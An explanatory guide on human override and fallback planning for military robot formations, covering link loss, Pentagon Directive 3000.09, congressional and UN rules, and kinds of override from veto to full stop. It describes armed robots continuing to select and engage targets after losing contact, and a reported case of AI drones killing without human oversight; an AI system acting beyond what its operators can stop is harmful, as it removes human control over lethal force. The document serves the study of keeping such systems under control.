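# Human override and fallback planning for military robot formations

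## Robot formations and the ways control over them is lost

A robot formation is a group of ground, air or sea robots that share one task, with or without soldiers among them. Several armed forces are now putting such groups into ordinary units to scout, carry supplies, clear mines and sometimes shoot. The robots do part of this work with nobody steering them, so a commander has to plan for human override and fallback before the operation begins. Human override is any human act that stops, changes or replaces what a robot is doing on its own. Fallback planning covers what the robots do when nobody can reach them, and how the operation continues if they fail.

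### One platoon and its twelve robots

One example is an infantry platoon of 18 soldiers and 12 robots, a simplified version of the US Army's experimental robot platoon that Young and Winstead described in *Human-Machine Integration* (2025). The robots are three wheeled vehicles that carry machine guns, two four-legged robots with cameras, two small camera drones, one larger reconnaissance drone, one drone that drops munitions, and three loitering munitions. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles until it has a target, then dives into it and explodes.

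The platoon's task is to take some farm buildings beyond a ridge. The larger drone goes first. It flies between waypoints by itself, while an operator behind the ridge watches the video and moves the waypoints when something looks interesting. The gun vehicles come next. Two soldiers operate each one, a driver and a gunner. On open ground the vehicle can follow a set route without the driver's help, but the gunner must aim and fire the gun. At the buildings, the four-legged robots go through the doors ahead of the soldiers. They place their own feet, and an operator steers them from room to room.

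The same two operators also fly the two small drones, and neither can do both jobs at once, so at least two of the twelve robots are always idle for lack of an operator. Counting drivers, gunners, drone crews and the sergeants who direct them, 14 of the 18 soldiers run robots, more than one soldier per robot. This matters for override because a soldier already steering one robot has little attention left for stopping another.

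### Who decides what

In remote control, a person steers the robot over a radio link, as with the four-legged robots. A semi-autonomous robot does parts of the task itself, and a person makes the choices in between. The reconnaissance drone, for example, flies itself along a route its operator chooses. An autonomous robot gets a task and some limits and works out the rest, like a supply truck that drives itself to a map reference and finds its own way round a fallen tree.

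For weapons, the words have a narrower meaning that depends on who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated by someone, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The US directive on autonomous weapons uses much the same wording. The platoon's loitering munitions are semi-autonomous as long as an operator chooses each target on a tablet. They would be autonomous if their software let them search a field and select targets themselves.

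"Autonomous" therefore describes a function better than a machine. The gun vehicle sometimes drives itself, but it never fires on its own. If a planner writes only "autonomous vehicle" in an order, the order does not specify who controls the gun.

People also speak of a human in, on or out of the loop, which is the cycle in which a system senses, chooses and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person before it acts. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an anti-drone turret that needed a person's authorisation to fire, one of the systems in an August 2026 trial of obstacle-breaching robots at Fort Bragg. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on US warships can work this way, firing on incoming missiles by criteria the crew set beforehand, because a missile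 leaves no time to approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the system has started. An example is a drone that flies off without any radio link and attacks what it finds in a given area.

For robots at a distance, these positions hold only while the radio link works. If the link fails on a weapon with a human in the loop, the weapon waits and does not fire. If it fails on a weapon with a human on the loop and the weapon carries on, the human is now out of the loop, even if the plan describes the weapon as supervised.

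All these definitions apply to one weapon at a time. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the military's definition should also cover the software that links many platforms, selects targets and directs force. This seems right for a formation. Suppose the platoon's drones detect forty objects and one program decides which five appear on the operator's tablet. The operator approves every shot, and so is in the loop by any ordinary definition, but can choose only among those five. Stopping such a formation may mean stopping the shared program, which a plan covering only the individual robots would miss.

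### Out of contact, out of action, or wrong

"We lost the robot" can mean several things, and the platoon has to respond differently to each.

Loss of control can mean link loss, the state in which operator and robot can no longer exchange commands and data, though the robot itself may be working perfectly. When the gun vehicles cross the ridge, the hill blocks the radio path, and nobody can send them commands even though their motors and cameras still work. Enemy jamming has the same effect. The platoon's own equipment can also break the link. Young and Winstead warn that radios, drones and robots can jam one another if nobody manages their frequencies. They also found that ground robots had trouble working at long range, and that a drone acting as a radio relay could extend their reach. But if all three gun vehicles depend on one drone and its battery runs out, the platoon loses contact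 with all of them at once.

In other cases the operator can still communicate with the robot, but it can no longer do its job. A bullet breaks a camera, a battery runs flat, or jamming blocks a drone's satellite positioning while its video still arrives. The operator knows this or soon finds out. Such losses are common. Young and Winstead call power management critical and write that much work remains on making the robots rugged. The commander then needs to know whether the remaining robots can do the task. If one gun vehicle of three has stopped, for example, the commander must judge whether two are enough to keep the defenders' heads down while the soldiers cross the yard.

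A robot can also do the wrong thing while it is working properly and in full contact with its operator. The drone's software labels a farmer's tractor as an armoured vehicle. A gun vehicle following its route turns into the ditch where the lead squad is lying. An operator types the wrong map reference and the robot goes there as instructed. No warning light comes on, because no part has failed. Frequent software changes may add to the risk. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a set of slides from its new office for robot programmes, lists a pipeline for updating software "at tactical edge", which means out with the units. Quick updates repair faults sooner, but they can also leave a crew with a robot that behaves differently from the one it trained on.

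A robot that nobody can contact has to rely on instructions it already carries. If a robot breaks, the commander needs another way to get the robot's work done. If a robot does the wrong thing, someone needs to notice and be able to stop it in time.

Some events belong under more than one of these headings. In Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027*, Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, then in charge of the Army office that was developing robot platoons, said he feared that a robot might wander off the battlefield or that an adversary might take one over. A robot that wanders off has probably lost its link and then done something unhelpful. A captured robot still works well and responds promptly, but it follows the adversary's commands, and its own crew may be unable to reach it. Rasch's office was putting much of its effort into redundant networks, which help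 with the first problem but do less to prevent capture, since each extra channel is another one an enemy can try.

A frozen picture on the operator's tablet may mean that the radio has failed or that the robot is disabled. If the crew mistakes a disabled robot for a lost link, the platoon waits for a robot that is not coming back, while the opposite mistake may lead soldiers to walk onto ground where an armed vehicle is still moving. Crews need an agreed way to tell which has happened, such as sending a small drone to look.

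### Where the armies stand in late 2026

The US Army's human-machine integrated formations (HMIF) programme aimed to put platoons much like the example into regular units. The Washington Times (2025) reported in March that the Army planned to field the first platoons by 2027, with one version for armoured units and another for infantry, so that machines rather than soldiers would make first contact with the enemy. Defense Daily gave the target as around fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

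The plan had three overlapping steps running to fiscal 2030, according to Breaking Defense. In the first, the robots would have little autonomy. They would scout or hide the unit's position, and soldiers would steer the armed ones from fairly close by. In the later steps, the robots would have more autonomy, work at greater distances, need fewer operators, and move on to attack missions.

The number of operators that robots need has been a persistent problem. In July 2024 a cavalry troop tried to run four robotic combat vehicles from two control vehicles and found that it needed a third control vehicle, as Lacdan reported in *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (2024). In some cases the Army was then using two soldiers for one robot. By August 2025 Rasch wanted one operator for four robots, according to Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract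 for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025). Each operator would then control eight times as many robots as when two soldiers shared one.

The 2027 date now looks doubtful. In August 2025 the Army was pulling back from its own ground autonomy software and still negotiating for a commercial replacement. Breaking Defense reported that two platoons' worth of upgraded robots would return to soldiers between October and December 2026 for exercises at the National Training Center in California. That October AeroVironment announced, in *AV Awarded U.S. Army RCCTO Contract for Kinesis*, that it would supply the control software for the programme's first step. By early December 2026 there seems to have been no public confirmation that soldiers had received the robots, and no new date.

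The organisation around the programme did change. The Army wound down its Robotic Combat Vehicle over cost and doubts that it would survive among armed drones, and in February 2026 it activated a new office, the Capability Program Executive for Mission Autonomy. The U.S. Army slides list autonomy for whole formations as the office's top priority. They do not mention HMIF, but they list Lt. Col. Jonathan Judy, who had presented HMIF a year earlier, as head of one of the teams. Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs, who runs the office, said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* that, at the outset, units had been left to connect their robots themselves and the robots worked one-to-one, without a network or common control. The aim appears to have survived, and newer plans have probably absorbed the programme and its date.

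There are many such plans. The Washington Times (2026) listed trials of robots-first tactics in three divisions and an engineer brigade. In July 2026 the Army picked four companies to build robots that open lanes through minefields under fire while their operators stay out of sight of the machines. Oliverio reports that the Army will assess the robot unit in early 2027, so it may still reach a verdict that year on a robot formation, though one with a different name.

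On 1 October 2026 the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. His memo, which Demarest described in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (2026), calls for autonomous units in at least six kinds of formation, including armour, aviation and supply. Lawrence reports in *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* (2026) that the command will begin with corps-level systems and create formations for long-range fires, protection, tanks, logistics and breaching. The Army wants its priority systems in the field by fiscal 2028.

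This Army command is part of the larger Autonomous Warfare Command, as Myers noted in *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the larger command on 30 September 2026 to speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the services. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities", roughly some of the powers over money and equipment that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing to set it up. The team's memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a name for the first permanent commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operational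 capability.

Congress must pass a law to create a new command of this kind. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if no law passes, so the headquarters may open on time with fewer powers than Hegseth announced. The October 2027 date applies only to the headquarters, so a platoon leader cannot tell from it when robots will arrive. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building unmanned forces quickly and cheaply and adapting them. It does not mention override or fallback, so that planning presumably falls, for now, to the services and the units that receive the robots.

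Israel used an AI-guided swarm of drones in combat in Gaza in May 2021, and CSIS counts software that coordinates many platforms as already in service in Ukraine and Russia. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that two years earlier ten AI-controlled drones, with no human oversight, had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers. The account is unproven, and press reports from May 2026 still described people as controlling operations. A Ukrainian drone maker said the weapon had no connection to its crew, not even video. If that is accurate, nobody could have called the drones back after launch.

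## Check what the rules require, and whether robots may use force out of contact

For American units, the main rule on sending out drones that nobody can call back is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. The directive is an internal order, so the department can change it without asking Congress. The law of war also applies, and no directive can override it.

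### Which robots the directive covers

The directive applies to weapons. It excludes unarmed platforms, mines, and munitions that an operator guides to the target by hand. In the example platoon, it covers seven of the twelve robots: the three gun vehicles, the drone that drops munitions, and the three loitering munitions. It doesn't cover the two four-legged robots or the three reconnaissance and camera drones. The directive therefore doesn't require anyone to be able to stop a four-legged robot, even though one could knock a soldier down a staircase.

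The directive covers the program that picks five of forty detected objects for the operator's tablet if the program is part of a weapon, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank selected ones. It is less clear whether the directive covers the program when it runs in a separate command system that serves many units, though the wider definition that CSIS proposes would include it.

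### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The best-known clause requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can meet the requirement by assessing an area, deciding to release the weapon and then letting it work alone. A person does not have to approve each shot, though many people read the clause that way. A separate Congressional Research Service note on a contract dispute (2026) also states that the requirement does not mean there is a human in the loop.

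The word "appropriate" is also open to interpretation. In a 2018 paper quoted in the primer, the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

The directive also defines autonomous weapons and sets out how they can be approved, which suggests that it does not ban them. The legal site Lawfare nevertheless describes a widespread belief, both inside and outside the department, that the directive prohibits certain kinds of weapon.

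In June 2026 a department official added to the confusion by telling a reporter for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", citing Directive 3000.09. The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop". Perhaps the official meant only that a person always decides to launch, which would fit the text. A planner who took the statement literally would expect a person to approve every engagement, which the directive does not guarantee.

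The directive also does not guarantee an override. It defines "operator-supervised autonomous weapons" as those that let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is the closest it comes to defining a working override. But only some autonomous weapons belong to this category, and senior officials may approve others that lack the feature. Planners therefore have to find out whether each weapon was approved on the assumption that someone would be monitoring it.

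### Ending an attack, asking for input and switching off

One clause requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe, and the department added the geographic area in 2023. It also weakened the standard for testing and training, which once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now have to give "sufficient confidence" that they will.

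Suppose an operator authorises a loitering munition to attack within an area of one kilometre by two for 15 minutes, and jamming cuts the link after six. The clause doesn't require the munition to stop then, because it is still within its limits. At minute 15, or earlier if the wind pushes it over the boundary, it must end the attack or request operator input. Without a link it can't request input, so it must end the attack. Losing the link therefore forces the munition to stop only when it reaches a limit the operator set. If the operator had set 60 minutes, the munition could have continued for 54 minutes after losing the link.

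The directive requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". It sets no time limit for deactivation and does not require the procedures to work under jamming. A "function" may also be less than the whole weapon, so an operator might switch off the targeting software while the vehicle keeps driving. The controls must show which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, and give feedback on the system's status.

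The directive also repeats the department's ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", commits the department to building AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. This goes further than the other clause because it requires an actual ability rather than a procedure. The principle does not specify whether a person or another program must disengage the system, so an automatic onboard cut-off might be enough.

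In the glossary, the Department of Defense lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of "failure", and designers must keep both the probability and the consequences of failure low. According to the same entry, this does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". A designer therefore has to prepare for a lost link, but does not have to make the weapon hold its fire whenever the signal drops.

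### The lost-link rule of 2012

The Department of Defense's older directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was more direct. It required designers to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms would not select and engage any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected. Under that rule, if one of the platoon's gun vehicles were cut off behind the ridge, it could not start choosing its own targets.

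The 2023 text omits that sentence, but part of its effect remains in the rules on senior review, the approval process for autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work as an autonomous weapon. A gun vehicle programmed to choose targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it needs approval as an autonomous weapon even if a gunner picks every target while the link holds.

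The loss is smaller than it looks, because the 2012 directive also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside its standard rules. A designer who wanted a gun that kept choosing targets could apply for permission then, as now. The versions differ more in how they treat faults. The old sentence required designers to prevent the behaviour, whatever its cause. Review now depends on what the weapon is meant to do, so a software error that makes a gun pick new targets does not count as an autonomous mode or trigger a review. General duties to test weapons and prevent unintended engagements still cover the error, but a commander who wants the old rule stated explicitly now has to write it into the order.

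### Senior review, its exemptions and its waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design lets people exercise judgment, that the weapon stays within its limits or stops, and that the way it will be used accounts for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they also check that programmers can change the software fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

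Several kinds of weapon need no such review, the largest group being semi-autonomous weapons. The directive also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. In 2023 the department extended this exemption to weapons that defend deployed robots. One of the platoon's gun vehicles could therefore shoot at drones attacking it without the three officials' approval, provided its gunner was supervising.

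Suppose jamming then cuts off the gunner. By definition, an operator-supervised weapon lets operators intervene even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists jamming as a cause of failure. A gun therefore appears not to qualify for the exemption unless operators have a second channel or some other way to stop it under jamming. A department lawyer might reply that the definition concerns the weapon's design, not every minute of its use. The text doesn't settle this, so a planner should raise it before deployment.

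How the platoon's robots fare when the link fails would then look roughly like this:

| What the robot does after link loss | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| A loitering munition flies on to the vehicle its operator selected | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| A loitering munition attacks a particular group of tanks its operator selected | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| A loitering munition searches a field for any armoured vehicle | Autonomous, needs senior review |
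| A gun vehicle keeps shooting at drones and nobody can stop it | Unclear, probably outside the exemption |
| A camera drone keeps filming | Outside the directive |

The table depends on the distinction between a specific group of targets and a type of target. A munition is semi-autonomous if the operator selects a group, such as "those four tanks by the barn", but a weapon that looks for a type, such as "any tank of that model", is choosing its own targets. Homing munitions that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. Whether such a weapon stays within the rules therefore depends partly on how the crew uses it. These tactics can fail if a delay lets a second vehicle drive into view.

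The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause did not allow anyone to skip the legal review, but the 2023 clause omits that restriction. This may matter less than it seems, because another part of the directive requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver does not cover that part. It also does not cover the clauses on human judgment, testing, and ending an attack or asking for input.

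Little about the review is public, so it is hard to judge how well it works. Lawfare cites a finding by congressional researchers that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, and adds that there is no evidence of a change since. When the 2023 version of the directive came out, experts told Breaking Defense that it clarified the process without imposing major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. There is also some reason to doubt that programmes follow written policy closely. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described an October report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. Officials had acknowledged that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, did not always adhere closely to the department's guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, so this raises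 concern about compliance but does not prove that anybody broke the directive.

The heads of the US combatant commands, who run operations, must use each weapon in line with its design, testing, operator training and approval. They must also ensure that nobody modifies a weapon to work autonomously without permission. If the tablet for a loitering munition has a "search and attack" setting but the approval covers only targets an operator selects, the platoon may not use that setting, even under heavy jamming. The directive also calls for testing after software changes to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. Such testing may be difficult when units update software in the field.

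### The revision due in September 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required yearly reviews after that. The department seems not to have published a revision by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the one to plan with, but anyone preparing an operation should first check the date on the current directive.

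The new version has to respect the memorandum's requirement that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An override would fit that definition, but so would a software repair made a week later. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, so a plan cannot count on the manufacturer to switch off a runaway robot.

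That last demand followed a dispute over who sets the limits. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Hegseth decided in January 2026 that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company.

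Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, worried that a quick update to the directive could speed up fielding, shorten testing or reduce the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that this was less of a concern because the military would put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He has a point, since no commander wants a gun that might fire on friendly troops. But reliability gives civilians less protection when the software consistently makes the same mistake, such as labelling a farmer's tractor as an armoured vehicle.

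*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions, at a time when there is no agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons". Small changes in wording could matter a great deal for human override. If the new text widened "specific target group" to include types of target, a munition that searches for any tank would be reclassified as semi-autonomous and would no longer need senior review, even though the munition itself had not changed.

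### What Congress requires

Congress has so far asked mainly to be told. The Congressional Research Service lists three duties, each from an annual defence authorisation act, the law that sets military policy for the year:

- The act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, with a description and the reasons.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
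- The act for fiscal 2026 requires notification of any waiver under the directive.

None of these lets the committees block a change or a waiver. They do make it harder for the department to drop a safeguard without the committees knowing, though the public may not find out.

Bills for fiscal 2027 would go further. The Senate's version of the defence act, as NOTUS described it in June, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless it incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from the directive and is just as vague in the bill, but once it was law the department could no longer delete it alone. The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Those reports might at last show how often these weapons do something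 their operators did not intend.

A Senate panel approved the rules, Arms Control Today reported, but the act was not yet final in October 2026. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was then urging lawmakers to include robust limits. The act still appears not to be final as of early December, so a planner should treat these provisions as proposals.

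### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2017 the talks moved to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus, so a single state can block an outcome. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that states still had no agreed definition of the weapons they were discussing. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban, which the United States does not support. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

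In its 2023 report, the expert group had already recommended that states, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The group adopted another text on 4 September 2026, and the convention's review conference made its own decision on 21 November. A text from an expert group does not bind armies by itself, and a new protocol to the convention would bind only the states that accept it. American units therefore remain under the directive and the existing law of war unless Washington changes their orders.

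An international rule on time and area would add little to what the directive already requires of a US weapon. A rule on intervention and deactivation could add more if it required the means of stopping a weapon to work under jamming, which the directive does not require.

Differences between countries' rules can also cause trouble within a formation. A partner nation might require that its operators always be able to deactivate their weapons, while the American robots working beside theirs are approved to continue without contact. If jamming then cuts contact, the partner's robots will stop and the American ones will carry on. The commander needs to know beforehand which robots will stop.

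### Should a robot be able to finish an attack alone?

One argument for letting robots use force out of contact is the risk of jamming. If robots hold their fire whenever the link fails, an enemy who knows this can protect itself by jamming the link. Jamming becomes more useful to the enemy as a unit depends more on armed robots. The Congressional Research Service gives the same military reason for autonomous weapons, saying they could operate where communications are degraded or denied and other systems might not. The US government also argued in 2018 that automated identification and engagement could make strikes more accurate and put civilians at less risk.

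Opponents reply that a person who releases such a weapon judges the situation at that moment, and the situation can change. A family may drive into the area, or soldiers may surrender, after which the law of war protects them. The commander also has to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, which is hard to do in advance for a target nobody has seen. If the weapon goes wrong, it is difficult to assign responsibility. If twenty robots run the same software, they may all make the same mistake, and nobody could tell the others to stop after the first one made it.

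Supporters have a good answer to part of this objection. Armies have always used weapons that nobody can stop once fired, such as artillery shells, which may be in the air for half a minute or more. An objection based only on the inability to intervene would also rule out most artillery.

An artillery crew chooses where a shell will land before firing, but an autonomous weapon can select its target after human control has ended. A landmine's victim is also determined after human control ends, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines, partly because they cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. In this dispute, "finishing an attack" can therefore mean either striking a target that a person has already chosen or letting the weapon select one after human control ends.

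Suppose an operator has selected a truck, and the link fails when the drone is 500 metres away and flying at 25 metres per second. In the 20 seconds before the drone arrives, somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second can cover 28 metres. A passer-by could still come too close, but the operator's decision is recent. Now suppose the link fails before the operator has selected anything, and the drone searches for 20 minutes. The same person could walk almost 1.7 kilometres in that time, and nobody will have looked at whatever the drone attacks.

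The jamming argument strongly supports allowing force in the 20-second case, but supports it much less in the 20-minute case, where a unit has other options. It can use a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, or move a relay closer, or send the robots home and fire artillery at something a soldier can see. Each option takes time or reduces range, and sometimes none will be available. A ban on all force without a link would rule out force in the 20-second case for a modest gain in safety. A general permission would also allow it in the 20-minute case, even though the jamming argument mostly concerns the 20-second one.

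### What three cases can show

The reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, in which ten drones are said to have killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers, is the closest thing to a trial of the 20-minute kind. The account is unproven, and even if accurate, it shows only that such a weapon can find and kill people. If "a couple" means two, at least eight drones did something else. They may have crashed, found nothing, or hit something that nobody counted. Anyone who wants to rely on weapons like these needs to know what those eight did, because that is where the errors would be. The drones reportedly had no link to lose, so the test could not show how a weapon behaves when jamming cuts a working link halfway through an attack.

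The deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, by contrast, may support a ban on robots using force without a link to an operator, but the deaths alone do not show who or what chose the target. If an operator watching live video mistook the civilians for soldiers, the link was working and such a ban would have changed nothing. If software selected them while nobody could intervene, the case directly supports a ban. If jamming threw a weapon off course, the better remedy might be to make weapons disarm when they can no longer determine their position. Investigators need records of the link and of how the weapon selected its target to tell these cases apart, so a commander who fields armed robots should insist that the robots store both.

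A Swedish drone offers a possible middle course. A person draws an area on a map and the drone has to stay inside it, so the operator can easily set the geographic limit the directive requires. The drone is evidence that such a boundary is practical, but not that everyone inside it is a lawful target. Someone still has to check who is in the area before drawing the boundary, and that information goes out of date.

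A planner can estimate how quickly a search for civilians goes out of date. Suppose the platoon's larger drone has searched the area and a belt two kilometres wide around it, and found no civilians. A car at 10 metres per second could cross the belt in 200 seconds, or a little over three minutes. If there are no roads and people can only walk, crossing takes about 24 minutes. So with a road nearby, a weapon that has lost its link should stop attacking after about three minutes, even if its battery would last for forty. The estimate fails if the drone missed people hiding in a cellar, which is quite likely in a village.

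The boundary also depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. An enemy who jams the control link may well jam satellite positioning too, and the drone could then cross the line without detecting it. If its position could be wrong by 300 metres, the operator should draw the line at least 300 metres inside the edge of the checked area. If the possible error grows larger than that margin, the drone can no longer determine whether it is within its limits. The safest reading of the directive's clause on limits is that the drone must then end the attack, because it cannot contact the operator.

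## Decide who may override the robots, and how

Directive 3000.09 requires procedures for switching off a weapon's functions, but it does not name the soldiers who may use them, and it does not cover the platoon's unarmed robots. So for each thing a robot may do, the platoon's own order has to name a person who can stop it and the signal that person will use. "Stop" alone is too vague, because an override can mean anything from cancelling one turn to halting all twelve robots.

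### From a veto to a full stop

The most limited override is a veto, which cancels one action and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. For example, a gun vehicle signals that it is about to take the left-hand track, and the driver presses "no". The link has to carry only two short messages, but the driver must be looking at the screen when the first one arrives. If shared software assigns tasks across the formation, it may respond to the veto by sending the next vehicle down the same track. A veto should therefore apply to every robot unless the operator limits it to one.

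A pause holds the robot where it is until somebody lets it continue, even if the link fails in the meantime. Not every robot can stand still, though. A small camera drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts, and a loitering munition has to keep flying, so it circles when paused. A gun vehicle can stop anywhere, but it becomes an easy target there and may block the track for whatever is behind it.

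Changing a robot's task or area takes more data, and the operator has to know what is in the new area. Each robot should confirm the change, since two robots working to different boundaries may be in each other's line of fire. Some robots cannot accept every change while moving. With the rescue-robot controls in *Hector UI* (2025), the operator can pause or stop a mission at any time, but has to halt it to make a change that the current behaviour does not support. Planners using such robots should allow for a halt as part of the change.

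Lowering a robot's level of autonomy keeps its task but gives more of the decisions to a person. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a three-level control system for mixed teams of robots. At mission level, the operator marks points of interest and the robots work out the tasks. At task level, the operator sends one robot to a position or starts a preset movement. At driver level, the operator steers. Each step down requires the link to hold for longer without a break and leaves the operator less time for the other robots.

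Takeover, in which a person steers directly, needs live video, steering commands and one operator's full attention. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe drone control as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying, the next handles the route, and the outermost handles the mission. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, a summary of work by a NATO research group, warn that transmission delays can rule out manual control of the inner loops. Over a relay, the platoon's driver might therefore be able to choose a vehicle's route but not keep it on the track.

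Steering one robot may also move others. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated teams of drones whose software keeps them in contact with one another. When the operator steered a single lead drone, the others followed to keep the group connected. In another mode, the operator moved, turned or stretched the whole group at once. In a trial with twenty people, those steering a single drone finished sooner when the control handle pushed back against their hand. Robots that follow the one being steered are useful on a search but could be dangerous for the platoon. If a driver takes over one gun vehicle to back it out of a ditch, two more might reverse towards the squad. Before the operation, the crew needs to know whether a takeover detaches the robot from its group.

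Stopping the whole formation takes the least skill but can do the most harm. One broadcast is enough if every robot receives it. Each robot should confirm receipt, because if the stop reaches only two of three gun vehicles, the third keeps advancing alone. The order must also specify which functions stop, since a gun vehicle with halted wheels can still shoot and a drone without power falls on whoever is below. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists override and shutdown as requirements and adds that they must not inadvertently harm the crew or the vehicle. If the platoon leader stops everything while a squad is crossing the yard, the soldiers lose their covering fire and the robots are left exposed.

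Stopping even one robot can leave a gap. If each gun vehicle covers one side of the farmhouse, halting one for a wrong turn leaves a side uncovered, and the order should name who covers it until the vehicle moves again. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites a comparison by Robinson and colleagues of search-and-rescue teams with and without human operators. Operators helped when they redirected robots to cover more ground or get past difficult terrain, but other interventions were unnecessary or made things worse. It usually makes sense to choose the lightest override that removes the danger. If a person may be in the line of fire, though, the operator should hold fire first and then look for a smaller remedy.

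### Waiting for a yes, or acting unless someone objects

Under management by consent, the robot proposes an action and doesn't take it until a person approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless somebody stops it, often within a set time, so it goes ahead if the operator doesn't respond. These are practical forms of having a person in the loop and on the loop, respectively.

Requiring the operator's consent takes up the operator's attention. If six robots each need an answer every two minutes and each answer takes 15 seconds, the operator spends 45 seconds of every minute answering. An operator under that pressure may begin to approve requests without reading them, even though the plan relies on a human reviewing each one.

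Experiments have not clearly shown which arrangement works best. Cummings and Mitchell describe two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues. In the first, people supervising up to four simulated aircraft did best when the software needed their consent to act, but the second found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell then had 12 people supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences, with three people using each of four versions of the software. In the exception version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Chat messages occasionally removed a target from the list, and the operator had to make sure that no drone attacked it.

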